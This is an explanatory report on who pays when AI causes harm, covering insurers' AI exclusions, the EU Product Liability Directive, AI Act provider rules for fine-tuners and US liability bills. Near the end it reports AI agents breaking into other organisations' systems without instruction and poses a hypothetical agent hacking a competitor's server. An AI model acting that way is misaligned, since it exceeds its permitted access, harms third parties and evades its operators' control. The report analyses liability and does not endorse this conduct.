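Insurers including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies. Regulators approved more than 80% of these requests, according to a report by The Information summarised in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most, and some exclusions took effect as early as January.

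Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but does not show how many policies contain it. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler in July that nobody yet knew what each insurer would do. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the insurance agents' trade group Big I, reports that exclusions made up 38% of filings in a review of more than 40,000 forms from the first months of the year. That figure covers exclusions of every kind, so it is weak evidence of how common AI exclusions are.

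A customer may also lose cover even if its policy has no obvious AI exclusion. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers are narrowing policies through changed definitions and questions on application forms. A firm cannot count on its professional liability policy to fill the gap either. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that AI exclusions are spreading through those policies too.

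### Why one model can produce thousands of claims

Insurers usually rely on accidents being mostly independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 clinics, each with a 1% chance per year of a $10 million claim. If the accidents are independent, the insurer will typically pay about ten claims a year, or $100 million. If every clinic uses the same model and one bad update would harm a patient at each of them, there is a 1% chance of 1,000 claims in a year. The average annual cost is still $100 million, but the insurer now needs $10 billion to pay every claim in a bad year.

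Lyons gives a similar example from manufacturing, in which a badly calibrated AI vision system passes an entire run of defective products before anyone notices. There is also little loss history for estimating how likely such a year is.

CG 40 47 goes well beyond this problem because it excludes injury "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines broadly as a system trained on data that can create content or responses. Suppose a nurse uses AI to summarise a patient's record and misreads the dose in the summary. An insurer could argue that any resulting injury arose out of AI, while the clinic could argue that it arose from the nurse's mistake. It is also unclear whether a "pass" verdict from Lyons's vision system counts as a "response".

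John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers have an interest in policies that are easy to sell, but the concern is reasonable because unclear policy wording contributed to the costly disputes between companies and their insurers over Superfund sites. A think tank's report found that policies that don't mention AI could also leave claims in dispute (described in Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*).

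### New policies for AI

Other insurers have started to sell AI cover. In September 2026, Beazley added cover for the cost of voluntarily shutting down an AI system and for regulatory penalties (Recamara, 2026, *Beazley launches cover for AI shutdowns, regulatory penalties*). CFC added AI cover to its intellectual property policy (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*). These products mainly protect the policyholder from its own costs or from copyright and similar claims, so they would not replace the cover that CG 40 47 removes for an injured patient's claim.

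Cowbell's policy, announced in November, comes closer. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes it as a separate liability policy for American businesses that use AI agents. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that it is meant for cases that standard cyber and general liability policies miss. In December, the cyber insurer Coalition announced policy changes that expand and confirm its AI cover.

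An insurer that covers harm from AI could require testing or charge careless customers more. But the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that insurers have so far regulated AI by refusing to cover it instead of setting standards. It adds that for many businesses, an activity they cannot insure is effectively prohibited.

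This argument is more convincing for a hospital whose lenders or customers insist on insurance than for a small software firm. Shavell's model suggests that a firm with few assets may keep selling its product uninsured, leaving its victims to bear the loss.

### Whether firms should be free to divide the loss

The case for letting contracts divide the loss is that businesses know their own risks and can price them. Suppose the clinic chain has a 1% chance each year of causing the $10 million injury, and the developer would bear 40% of the loss. The developer would have to raise its $200,000 annual fee by about 20% to cover its expected cost of $40,000. The chain might prefer to keep the lower fee, take on the developer's share of the loss, and pay a nurse to check the answers.

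The developer often cannot tell which of its customers are risky. If it had to bear the losses and charged every customer the same price, a company that uses the model to write birthday cards would help pay for the clinic's accidents. A customer that bears its own risk has a reason to control it. Anthropic's terms call the limits on liability "an essential basis of the bargain".

But the chain can price a risk only if it can estimate that risk. The chain cannot inspect the developer's training data, and an update may change the model after the chain has tested it. OpenAI's 2025 agreement let a customer terminate after an update that materially reduced what the service could do, but only within five business days of OpenAI's notice. A slight decline in the model's ability to spot drug interactions might never trigger a notice.

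A small clinic also has little power to negotiate, and switching suppliers would not help much when several large ones use the same cap. The copyright indemnities suggest that developers can offer better terms. They cover a risk that customers cannot easily check, since only the developer knows everything it trained on. Customers cannot easily check for a fault that an update introduces either. Developers could reasonably reply that the risk of injury depends much more on what the customer builds. That is a reason for customers to cover injuries caused by their own design choices, but not those caused by the developer's update.

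Letting firms divide liability by contract is easiest to defend when each firm can test the model, negotiate and pay for harm. A large hospital group may be able to do all three, but a clinic with three doctors probably can't. Even a fair bargain between two firms can hurt patients if it moves the loss to the firm with less money. That firm may be unable to pay an injured patient, who got no discount for bearing that risk.

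## The European Union's Product Liability Directive

In the European Union, no contract can limit what the maker of a defective product owes to a person the product injures. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), or the Product Liability Directive, extends this protection to AI. It replaces a 1985 law that left it unclear whether software was a product. The EU's 27 member states have until December 9, 2026, to bring their own laws into line with it.

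The directive covers only products that a business places on the EU market, or first puts into use there, after December 8, 2026. The 1985 rules still govern products released earlier. The original text said "after December 9", which would have left products released on that day under neither law. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date.

### What a patient has to prove

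Software counts as a product whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud, so a model behind an API should count too. Information does not count, so the developer could argue that the assistant's answer about ibuprofen was only information, which is the same problem as in the *Garcia* case. The directive does not say how courts should treat generated text.

Liability is strict, so the patient has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider its foreseeable uses, whether it keeps learning after its release, and how other products may affect it. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The existence of a better version does not by itself prove a defect, so the patient would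 need more evidence than the old model's higher score on drug interactions.

The patient can ask the court to order disclosure of that evidence. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, a defendant must disclose the relevant records it holds, though the court can protect trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The directive leaves disclosure by parties she has not sued to national law. This gives her a reason to sue the developer as well as the modifier, since the developer has the test results for its update.

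Courts must also presume a defect if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. In a technically complex case, a patient who faces excessive difficulty proving her claim need only show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely, without explaining how the model works internally. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. They make it easier to prove that the assistant was defective than that the fault lay in the developer's model.

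Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to some property and data. The directive does not cover discrimination alone, so a case like Mobley's against Workday would depend on other laws.

### Who the patient can sue

| Who may be liable | Condition | In the clinic case |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Its product was defective | The modifier, which made the assistant |
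| Component maker | Its component was defective and made the product defective | The developer, if its model was defective |
| Firm that substantially modified a product | It acted outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplied the result or put it into use | A modifier that retrained downloaded weights |
| Importer or authorised representative | The manufacturer is outside the EU | An American developer's European representative |
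| Fulfilment company, which stores and ships goods | There is no importer or representative in the EU | Probably nobody |
| Distributor, and some online marketplaces | Nobody can identify a liable firm in the EU, and the distributor does not name one, or its own supplier, within a month | Possibly the clinic |

The first three are liable at the same time, so the patient can start with whichever has the most money. An importer or representative is liable in addition to the foreign manufacturer, while the last two are liable only as fallbacks. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, requires foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU (European Commission, 2025), and the patient may be able to sue that representative.

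A clinic that puts its own name on the assistant may count as its manufacturer, and a clinic that builds an assistant for its own use does. Otherwise, national law on negligence or medical care would determine whether the clinic is liable for enabling the assistant to answer medication questions.

The clinic's mistake would not reduce what the modifier owes the patient, because a third party's conduct does not lower a manufacturer's liability for a defective product. Under this rule, if the jury in the Tesla case had found the car defective, Tesla would have owed the victims their whole loss instead of 33% of it. A victim's own carelessness can still reduce the award.

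The developer has a defence similar to the American component-supplier rule. It owes nothing if its model was not defective, or if it proves that the defect came from the assistant's design or the modifier's instructions. If the harm arises only from the combination of the update and the modifier's training, the modifier will probably have to pay alone.

### Who controls a fine-tuned model

A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product. It loses this defence if the defect came from software, an update or a substantial modification within its control. The developer in the clinic case therefore remains liable for a defect that its own update introduced. It would also be liable for failing to supply an update needed to keep the model safe.

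Under the directive, a modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer made, authorised or consented to it. When a modifier fine-tunes a model through an API, the developer runs the training on its own servers and charges for the service, so it has arguably authorised the change. The developer could then be liable for a defect that the modifier's data caused.

A modifier that downloads open weights and retrains them on its own machines is more likely to be outside the developer's control. But an open licence permits modification, which may count as authorisation, and the directive does not define how specific an authorisation must be. If the developer had no control and the change was substantial, the modifier becomes the manufacturer of the new model. It can avoid liability by proving that the defect lies in a part its changes did not affect. This is hard to prove for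 a neural network because fine-tuning can alter weights throughout the model.

This defence is less useful to a firm that builds a whole assistant. The firm is the assistant's manufacturer even if its fine-tuning was trivial, and it is liable for a defective model that it built into the assistant. How much fine-tuning counts as substantial therefore matters most for firms that supply retrained models for others to build on. It also affects time limits, because a victim's right to compensation normally expires ten years after a product's release, and a substantial modification restarts the ten-year period.

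### How the firms divide the bill

Firms liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so a liable developer would have to cover whatever an insolvent modifier could not pay. The European Union left the division of liability between firms to national law, so the same accident could produce different shares in different countries.

The ban on limiting liability by contract protects only the victim. A cap like those in the API terms could still restrict what the developer and modifier can recover from each other, if national law enforces it.

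The directive expressly allows one such bargain. A manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product can agree not to seek recourse, meaning repayment of damages, from that company if the software proves defective. The software company must have been a micro or small enterprise, counting any linked companies, when it released the software. The victim can still sue either firm, but the software company has less reason to prevent defects if it expects victims to collect from the richer manufacturer.

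This waiver protects suppliers, so it would not help a small modifier that buys access from a large developer. The modifier would benefit only if it sold its software to a larger company, such as a maker of hospital systems.

### Undiscoverable defects and free models

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a manufacturer cannot rely on its own ignorance. If the manufacturer keeps control of the product after release, the test also covers that later period. A developer that still controls its AI system might therefore lose the defence when researchers publish a new way to find the defect.

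This defence would be weak in the clinic case because anyone could have asked the model about warfarin and ibuprofen. It would be stronger for a failure that no known test could have revealed. Unpredictable behaviour alone would not establish the defence because, according to the directive's introduction, a manufacturer remains liable for a product it designed to be capable of unexpected behaviour.

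Member states may remove this defence. The law firm Reed Smith is tracking the national laws, and its *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence. Germany will keep it except for genetic engineering products.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its maker develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. If a university publishes a model this way and a company builds it into a product, the company, not the university, is liable for the model's defects. If the company goes bankrupt, an injured person still has no claim against the university under the directive.

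It is less clear whether the directive applies when a large company publishes a model's weights for free. Giving a product away can still be commercial, and the directive applies if the company supplies the software in exchange for personal data, unless it uses the data only for a few purposes such as improving the software's security or compatibility. A model whose licence restricts who may use it might not qualify as open source.

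The directive allows but does not require member states to compensate victims when no liable party can be found or all are insolvent. States may use an existing compensation scheme for the industry concerned or set up a new one, preferably without using public revenue. These schemes would pay the victims, whereas EPA's orphan-share policy reduces what solvent companies owe.

### When a modifier becomes a provider under the AI Act

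The AI Act regulates safety but does not compensate victims. Most of its duties for general-purpose models fall on the "provider", usually the developer. The Act does not say how much a firm must change an existing model to become the provider of a new one, so the European Commission proposed a test in its July 2025 guidelines. Under this test, the firm becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or "systemic risk", the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

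As a rough measure, the Commission counts a modifier as a provider if its training uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. The clinic's modifier would use far less. Suppose the original model was trained on 10 trillion words and the modifier's conversations contain 5 million. Computation grows roughly in proportion to the amount of text, so training on the conversations once would take about one two-millionth of the original computation.

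A modifier that does not know how much computation was used to train the original model, and cannot estimate it, uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other models. A modifier can therefore face a lower limit because the developer kept the figure secret. If a model with systemic risk took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a modifier that knows this can use up to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP without becoming a provider. A modifier that can neither find out nor estimate the figure reaches the limit at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a sixth as much.

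The Commission acknowledged that few modifications currently meet the test, but it expects more to do so as modifiers use more computing power. A modifier that becomes a provider generally has to document only its own changes and data. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier must also assess and reduce the new model's systemic risks.

High-risk AI systems, such as hiring tools, have a separate rule. The Act defines a substantial modification to such a system as a change that was not planned for in the original safety assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose (quoted in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, 2026).

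### Why the liability test may differ

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the guidelines are not binding and apply only to the AI Act. The Product Liability Directive has its own definition of a substantial modification, in two parts. If product safety law already sets a threshold for the product, courts use that. If not, a change is substantial when it meets two conditions:

- It alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's original risk assessment did not foresee.
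- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or increases the risk.

Neither condition involves computing power. Training a medical model on a few thousand badly chosen conversations could make it more dangerous while using almost no computation. Whoever modified the model this way could be a manufacturer for liability purposes without being a provider under the Commission's test.

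Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that a firm that becomes a new provider under the AI Act should also become a new manufacturer under the directive, because the Act is the relevant product safety law. Using the same test for both would be simpler for companies. But the Act's definition of substantial modification covers high-risk systems, and Hacker and Holweg have to extend it by analogy to general-purpose models. A court could decide that the Act sets no threshold for those models and use the directive's own test.

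If courts adopted the Commission's one-third rule, matching the tests would also make it very hard to hold a fine-tuner liable as a modifier. Hacker and Holweg avoid this by rejecting a test based only on computation, because even minimal fine-tuning can cause large, unexpected changes in a model's behaviour. In their version, a firm would also become a provider if a structured review of the likely consequences found a major new risk. They expect light fine-tuning on ordinary industrial data to pass this review, but not fine-tuning on biased or otherwise risky data.

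### How scholars would assign the blame

Hacker and Holweg would divide liability by testing the original model and the modified one on the same questions. If only the modified model produces the harmful answer, the modifier would be liable. If the original produces it in a statistically significant number of cases, the developer would be liable. Both may be jointly and severally liable if the modifier made an existing fault worse. They propose a voluntary archive of original models to make the comparison possible. A new law could presume a developer at fault if it had not deposited its model, unless the developer proved otherwise.

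In the clinic case, a court might ask both models 10,000 questions about drug interactions. If the original gave dangerous answers to 2% and the modified version to 9%, both firms contributed. This would be far better evidence than the firms' accusations against each other. But statistical significance is a poor measure of whether a product is defective, since a large enough test can detect an error rate too small to matter. The comparison also needs a copy of the exact version the patient used, which a developer may have retired.

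In *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, Zhang (2026) argues that the law wrongly treats fine-tuning as ordinary use of a model, even though it changes what the model can do and which risks it poses. Zhang would base liability on control and require modifiers to disclose risks and keep records. In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) also treats control as a reason for responsibility, along with foreseeability, benefit and capability. He calls for clearer guidance on when a fine-tuner becomes a provider, perhaps based on how far the model's behaviour has changed.

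Control is a sensible starting point, but more than one firm may have it. When a firm fine-tunes a model through an API, it controls the data while the developer controls the weights. Timing is a further problem, because EU product law treats a modification as a single event, while some AI agents change continuously (*AI Agents Under EU Law*, 2026). Under the directive, a product substantially modified by continuous learning becomes new when the change actually happens, but that moment may go unnoticed.

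### National laws and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Many states are late. In August 2026, Reed Smith counted three that had finished their laws: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve more had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline.

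A directive does not normally impose duties on private companies until a state puts it into national law, so victims in states that do this late may have to rely on older rules. National laws may also differ. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals seem to make it easier for claimants to use the presumptions for complex cases, which the directive may not allow.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make it easier to prove claims under national negligence law, which covers harms such as defamation that the product directive leaves out. The Commission formally withdrew it on October 6, 2025, because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" between the European Parliament and the member states, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026). Hacker and Holweg think the withdrawal may have been hasty. They warn that people harmed by a product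 from a long supply chain may find it difficult or impossible to prove fault.

Calls for a new law grew in 2026 after AI agents got out of test environments and entered other organisations' systems. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, told Jahangir (2026) that several members of the European Parliament, including Kim van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, had pointed to gaps in the law. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, maintains that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks from autonomous agents.

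The product directive would not fill this gap in the Hugging Face incident, because Hugging Face is a company and companies cannot claim under it. Even a person harmed by an experimental model might lose, because a developer is not liable if it proves that it never placed the model on the market or put it into service. Regulators can fine a company that breaks the AI Act, but the fine does not compensate victims. Some countries, including Germany, let victims sue over a breach of a law meant to protect them. Hacker and Holweg argue that the AI Act is such a law, but a victim would still have to prove the breach.

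## American bills that divide liability between developers and deployers

The United States has no federal counterpart to the Product Liability Directive, so people injured by AI products mostly sue under state law. Members of Congress have proposed several ways to change this, the most detailed of which is the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937). Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on September 29, 2025. The bill went to the Judiciary Committee, according to congress.wiki.

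### Four ways to hold a developer liable

Durbin and Hawley's *AI LEAD Act* would treat AI systems as products and let an injured person sue the developer in federal court. It covers more kinds of harm than the EU directive, including financial loss and damage to a person's reputation. The person would have to prove that the harm resulted from one of the following:

- The developer did not take reasonable care in designing the system.
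- The developer did not take reasonable care to give adequate instructions or warnings.
- The system did not live up to an express promise the developer had made about it.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it, even if somebody then misused it in a foreseeable way.

A patient who claims the design was careless would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer. In the clinic case, she could point to the previous version of the model, which was better at spotting drug interactions. She would not need an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out that the bill does not expressly define this term. The court could also infer a defect from the type of accident, without proof of what went wrong inside the model.

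To win a claim for failure to warn, she would have to prove that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it. The developer would be in a weak position if its own tests had shown the decline and it had told nobody. A claim for a broken promise would help her less, because developers that supply their models "as is" make few promises.

The claim for a dangerous defect is the only one of the four based on strict product liability, and the patient could bring it even if she had never dealt with the developer. The bill requires plaintiffs to show an alternative design only for careless-design claims, so the patient might avoid that requirement by arguing that the model was defective instead. Courts could prevent this by reading a similar requirement into the word "defective".

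The bill requires the defect to exist when the developer sells or distributes the system, so it is better suited to a product that leaves the seller's control than to a model offered through an API. The clinic's developer changed the model after the modifier had signed up. If a court did not treat the update as a new distribution, the developer could argue that the bill does not cover the defect because it arose after distribution. The EU directive avoids this problem by keeping manufacturers liable for defects that their own updates introduce.

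### When a modifier or a clinic counts as a developer

The bill defines "developer" broadly enough to include most firms that modify an AI system. Anyone who designs an AI system is a developer, and design includes choosing training data and fine-tuning. The firm that built the patient assistant would therefore probably count as a developer of the assistant, as would the firm that trained the model.

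A deployer is anyone who uses or operates a system, for itself or for others. It would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or caused the harm by intentionally misusing it, contrary to its intended use.

The clinic turned on the setting that lets the assistant answer medication questions, although the modifier's manual advised against it. The patient could argue that this was intentional misuse. The clinic could reply that answering such questions was an intended use, because the modifier had built the setting and sold the product to clinics. The clinic also failed to connect the assistant to its patients' records, but that was only careless, and the bill creates no claim against a careless deployer. The patient might still have a claim under state law, which the bill would override only where the two conflict.

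A modification is substantial only if it changes the system's design, purpose or use, and the developer neither authorised it nor could reasonably have anticipated it. Fine-tuning through a developer's API is authorised, so it would not count. A developer that publishes its model's weights can reasonably expect people to retrain them, and even to remove safeguards that its licence requires them to keep, so those changes would not count either.

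A developer is not strictly liable for harm caused solely by a substantial modification, but the developer of an open-weight model could rarely use that defence. A victim would still have to prove that the model was defective when the developer released it, so the developer would not automatically be liable for harm from every dangerous copy.

### If the developer is bankrupt

Suppose a single developer made the whole assistant, the clinic neither modified nor misused it, and the patient's loss is $1 million. If the patient sues both firms and the developer is solvent, the court must dismiss the clinic at the clinic's request. The developer then pays the full $1 million.

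If bankruptcy keeps the developer out of the lawsuit, the court may hold the clinic liable to the same extent as the developer. The clinic could then owe $1 million even if it had done nothing wrong. The bill would let the clinic seek reimbursement and legal costs from the developer, but a bankrupt company is unlikely to pay much. The same rule applies when the developer is beyond the court's reach, and the right to reimbursement is more useful against a foreign company that has money.

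A deployer would therefore have a strong reason to ask how much money and insurance its supplier has. This could make hospitals reluctant to buy from start-ups. Using a model from an anonymous uploader would also be riskier, because the deployer might be liable for the uploader's mistakes. But a three-doctor clinic may not be able to judge a software company's finances, and it may not have $1 million either.

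The rule is less clear when the developer is a party to the lawsuit but short of money. If the developer has only $400,000, the court does not have to dismiss the clinic, because the developer cannot pay the likely award. But the clinic takes the developer's place only if the developer is not a party. Read literally, the bill could keep the clinic in court without making it pay the missing $600,000. A developer could also go bankrupt after the court had dismissed the clinic, and the bill has no express procedure for bringing the clinic back.

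In the original three-firm case, both the model's developer and the modifier may be "developers". If only the modifier is bankrupt, the clinic could argue that it should be dismissed because one developer is still solvent. The bill refers only to "the developer" and does not settle whether one solvent developer is enough.

### A contradictory rule for shared fault

If the clinic had substantially modified the assistant, both firms could be liable. The bill would make each one "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". These terms contradict each other, because a firm that owes only its own portion has several-only liability.

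Durbin and Hawley's section-by-section summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, leaves out the bill's words about portions and states only that a developer and a deployer may be jointly and severally liable if each contributed to the harm. That suggests the senators wanted the ordinary joint rule, but a court would give more weight to the text of the law.

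Suppose the developer is 60% responsible for the $1 million loss and the clinic 40%. The two readings give different results only if the clinic cannot pay.

| Who is bankrupt | Patient receives, if liability is joint | Patient receives, if each firm owes only its portion |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Developer, which is not in the lawsuit | $1,000,000 from the clinic | $1,000,000 from the clinic |
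| Clinic | $1,000,000 from the developer | $600,000 from the developer |

In the second row, the clinic owes $400,000 for its own part and can also owe the developer's $600,000. No similar rule makes a developer pay a bankrupt deployer's share. If courts chose the narrower reading, the bill would protect patients when the developer can't pay but not when the clinic can't, which is odd because the deployer is often the firm with less money.

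### Contracts, foreign developers and past harm

The bill would also weaken the supplier contracts that now shift losses between firms. A developer could not enforce a term that waived a deployer's rights, ruled out a court or procedure, or "unreasonably" limited liability for harm the system caused. Arbitration clauses might be unenforceable as a result. A cap on liability equal to 12 months' fees might be too, at least if the fees were $200,000 and the developer's share of the loss was $4 million.

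The ban is less certain to cover indemnities. A customer's promise to reimburse the developer does not limit what the developer owes the patient, although it may leave the developer with nothing to pay in the end. The bill does not mention such promises, but a court could decide that they amount to an unreasonable limit.

Before offering a system in the United States, foreign developers would have to name an agent there to receive legal papers. The agent would make it easier to start a lawsuit but would not owe the damages. A patient who won against a foreign company with no American assets might still struggle to collect.

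The bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm had already happened. People would have four years to sue after they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. A developer could therefore face strict liability for a model it released when courts were more likely to ask only whether it had been careful. Covering earlier releases would compensate more victims, but the developer could not go back and test those models differently.

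In a fact sheet, Durbin and Hawley argue that the bill would make companies design for safety without specifying which steps to take. They list 12 endorsers, including the AI company Bria AI and the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, who could benefit from a new type of lawsuit.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, included similar rules in the Trump America AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages released in March 2026. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) reports that developers and deployers would be jointly and severally liable if both contributed to the harm. The draft also covers copyright, child safety and data centers, so opponents have many other reasons to resist it.

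### Colorado's dispute over joint liability

Colorado legislators considered a joint liability rule for AI before the AI LEAD Act appeared. The state's 2024 AI Act required developers and deployers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Only the attorney general could enforce it.

In a special session in August 2025, legislators considered making developers and deployers jointly and severally liable for violations arising from a deployer's use of a system. Technology companies objected that they would have to pay for what their customers did. That objection is reasonable when a customer gives biased criteria to a sound hiring tool, but weaker when the tool itself is biased, because the customer usually cannot inspect how the developer trained it.

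The legislature dropped the joint rule and delayed the start of the 2024 Act from February to June 2026. In May 2026 it replaced the Act with a narrower law on automated decisions, which also left out the joint rule.

### The administration's case for liability

By autumn 2026, the Trump administration was also arguing for liability, but as a substitute for new rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, believe existing liability laws would work better than new regulation. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Bessent telling Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate".

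The argument has some force, because a regulator has to decide in advance which tests a company should run, while a company that expects to pay for accidents can choose the cheapest way to prevent them. But this works only if the company expects to pay, and current law gives it little guidance. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland that it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do.

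Bessent's word "creators" suggests that developers should pay, but existing law has no general rule requiring them to. Judges could develop one over many years of lawsuits. If the administration wants liability to influence how companies build models now, it has a reason to support a statute that settles who pays.

The White House has also relied on warnings and promises. In late September, AI executives signed a safety commitment that President Trump called "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). On October 9, a White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. Eastland notes that the task force did not say what would happen to companies that don't. An injured company cannot use either statement to collect damages.

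### Two proposals about AI agents

AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, including government websites. Liability under the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally depends on what a person intended, and apparently nobody had told these agents to hack. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned in a Bloomberg interview that nobody might be legally responsible for an agent's hacking, even where a person who did the same would be a criminal, as Stanciuc reports.

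Paul Ohm of Georgetown University was more optimistic about civil claims. At a Senate hearing on September 30, he said that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's powers over unfair business practices could be used against AI companies. He agreed that the need to prove intent could limit criminal cases, and he urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

Hawley chaired that hearing. The next day, he and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the bill as already introduced.

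*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes a bill from US senators that would amend the hacking law and set different liability standards for operators and developers of AI agents. An operator, meaning whoever runs the agent, would be liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and had not put reasonable safeguards in place. Both could face civil and criminal liability, and federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

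The developer's standard is close to negligence, which is common in claims for damages but harsh in a criminal case, because a developer could commit a crime by overlooking an ability it should have noticed. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. Hawley had earlier described the bill as covering "reckless" design, which would be harder to prove than a lack of reasonable safeguards.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a stricter rule on October 7. Her news release describes the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act as a discussion draft. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Stanciuc adds that a developer would be responsible for the harm even if it had taken reasonable care.

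Suppose a shipping company asks an agent to find cheaper freight rates, and the agent breaks into a competitor's server and causes $2 million of damage. The developer had tested the agent carefully and added sensible safeguards, and the shipping company had no reason to expect an attack. Neither firm would be liable under the Hawley-Murphy bill, but the developer could owe the $2 million under the CLAIM Act.

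The AI LEAD Act might not help the competitor. Its definitions treat companies as possible claimants, but its list of who may sue includes only attorneys general, individuals and groups of individuals. Even if the competitor could sue, it would have to show that the agent was defective and unreasonably dangerous, or that the developer was careless.

| Proposal | Who may be liable | Standard | How firms share the loss | Status in early December 2026 |
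|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers that modify or misuse a system or stand in for an absent developer | Negligence, broken promises and strict liability for defects | Joint and several, but "for the portion" each caused | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025 |
| Trump America AI Act | Developers, and deployers that modify or misuse a system | Negligence, broken promises and strict liability | Joint and several if both contributed | Discussion draft released in March 2026 |
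| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators of agents | Reasonable safeguards for developers, knowledge of reckless behaviour for operators | None reported | Announced in October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Developers | Liability even with reasonable care | None reported | Discussion draft released in October 2026 |

The sharing rule would matter under both autumn proposals. If the shipping company had ignored warnings that the agent was probing other firms' servers, a developer sued under the CLAIM Act would want to recover part of the $2 million from the company. Without a right to do so, the developer would have to pay for its customer's carelessness.

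### Opponents' arguments

Hawley's Republican colleagues at the September hearing mostly worried about China. Senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst said the United States had to remain competitive in AI. If American developers had to pay for accidents and Chinese developers didn't, buyers might switch to cheaper Chinese models.

The AI LEAD Act would partly offset the advantage of foreign developers that American courts can't reach, but only for sales within the United States. A hospital that chose a cheaper model from such a company in China could owe whatever the company would have owed, so the lower price would come with a risk of liability. The bill would not help American developers compete abroad, and they might have to spend some of their revenue from American sales on more lawsuits.

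Another objection is that developers should not pay for what other people do with their tools. The Fulcrum describes a "light-touch" federal framework that takes this position and warns Congress against open-ended liability that could produce too many lawsuits. The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations* makes a similar argument about a bill on financial AI. It suggests that policymakers are targeting AI providers because these companies can afford to pay, and that this is a clumsy way to assign blame.

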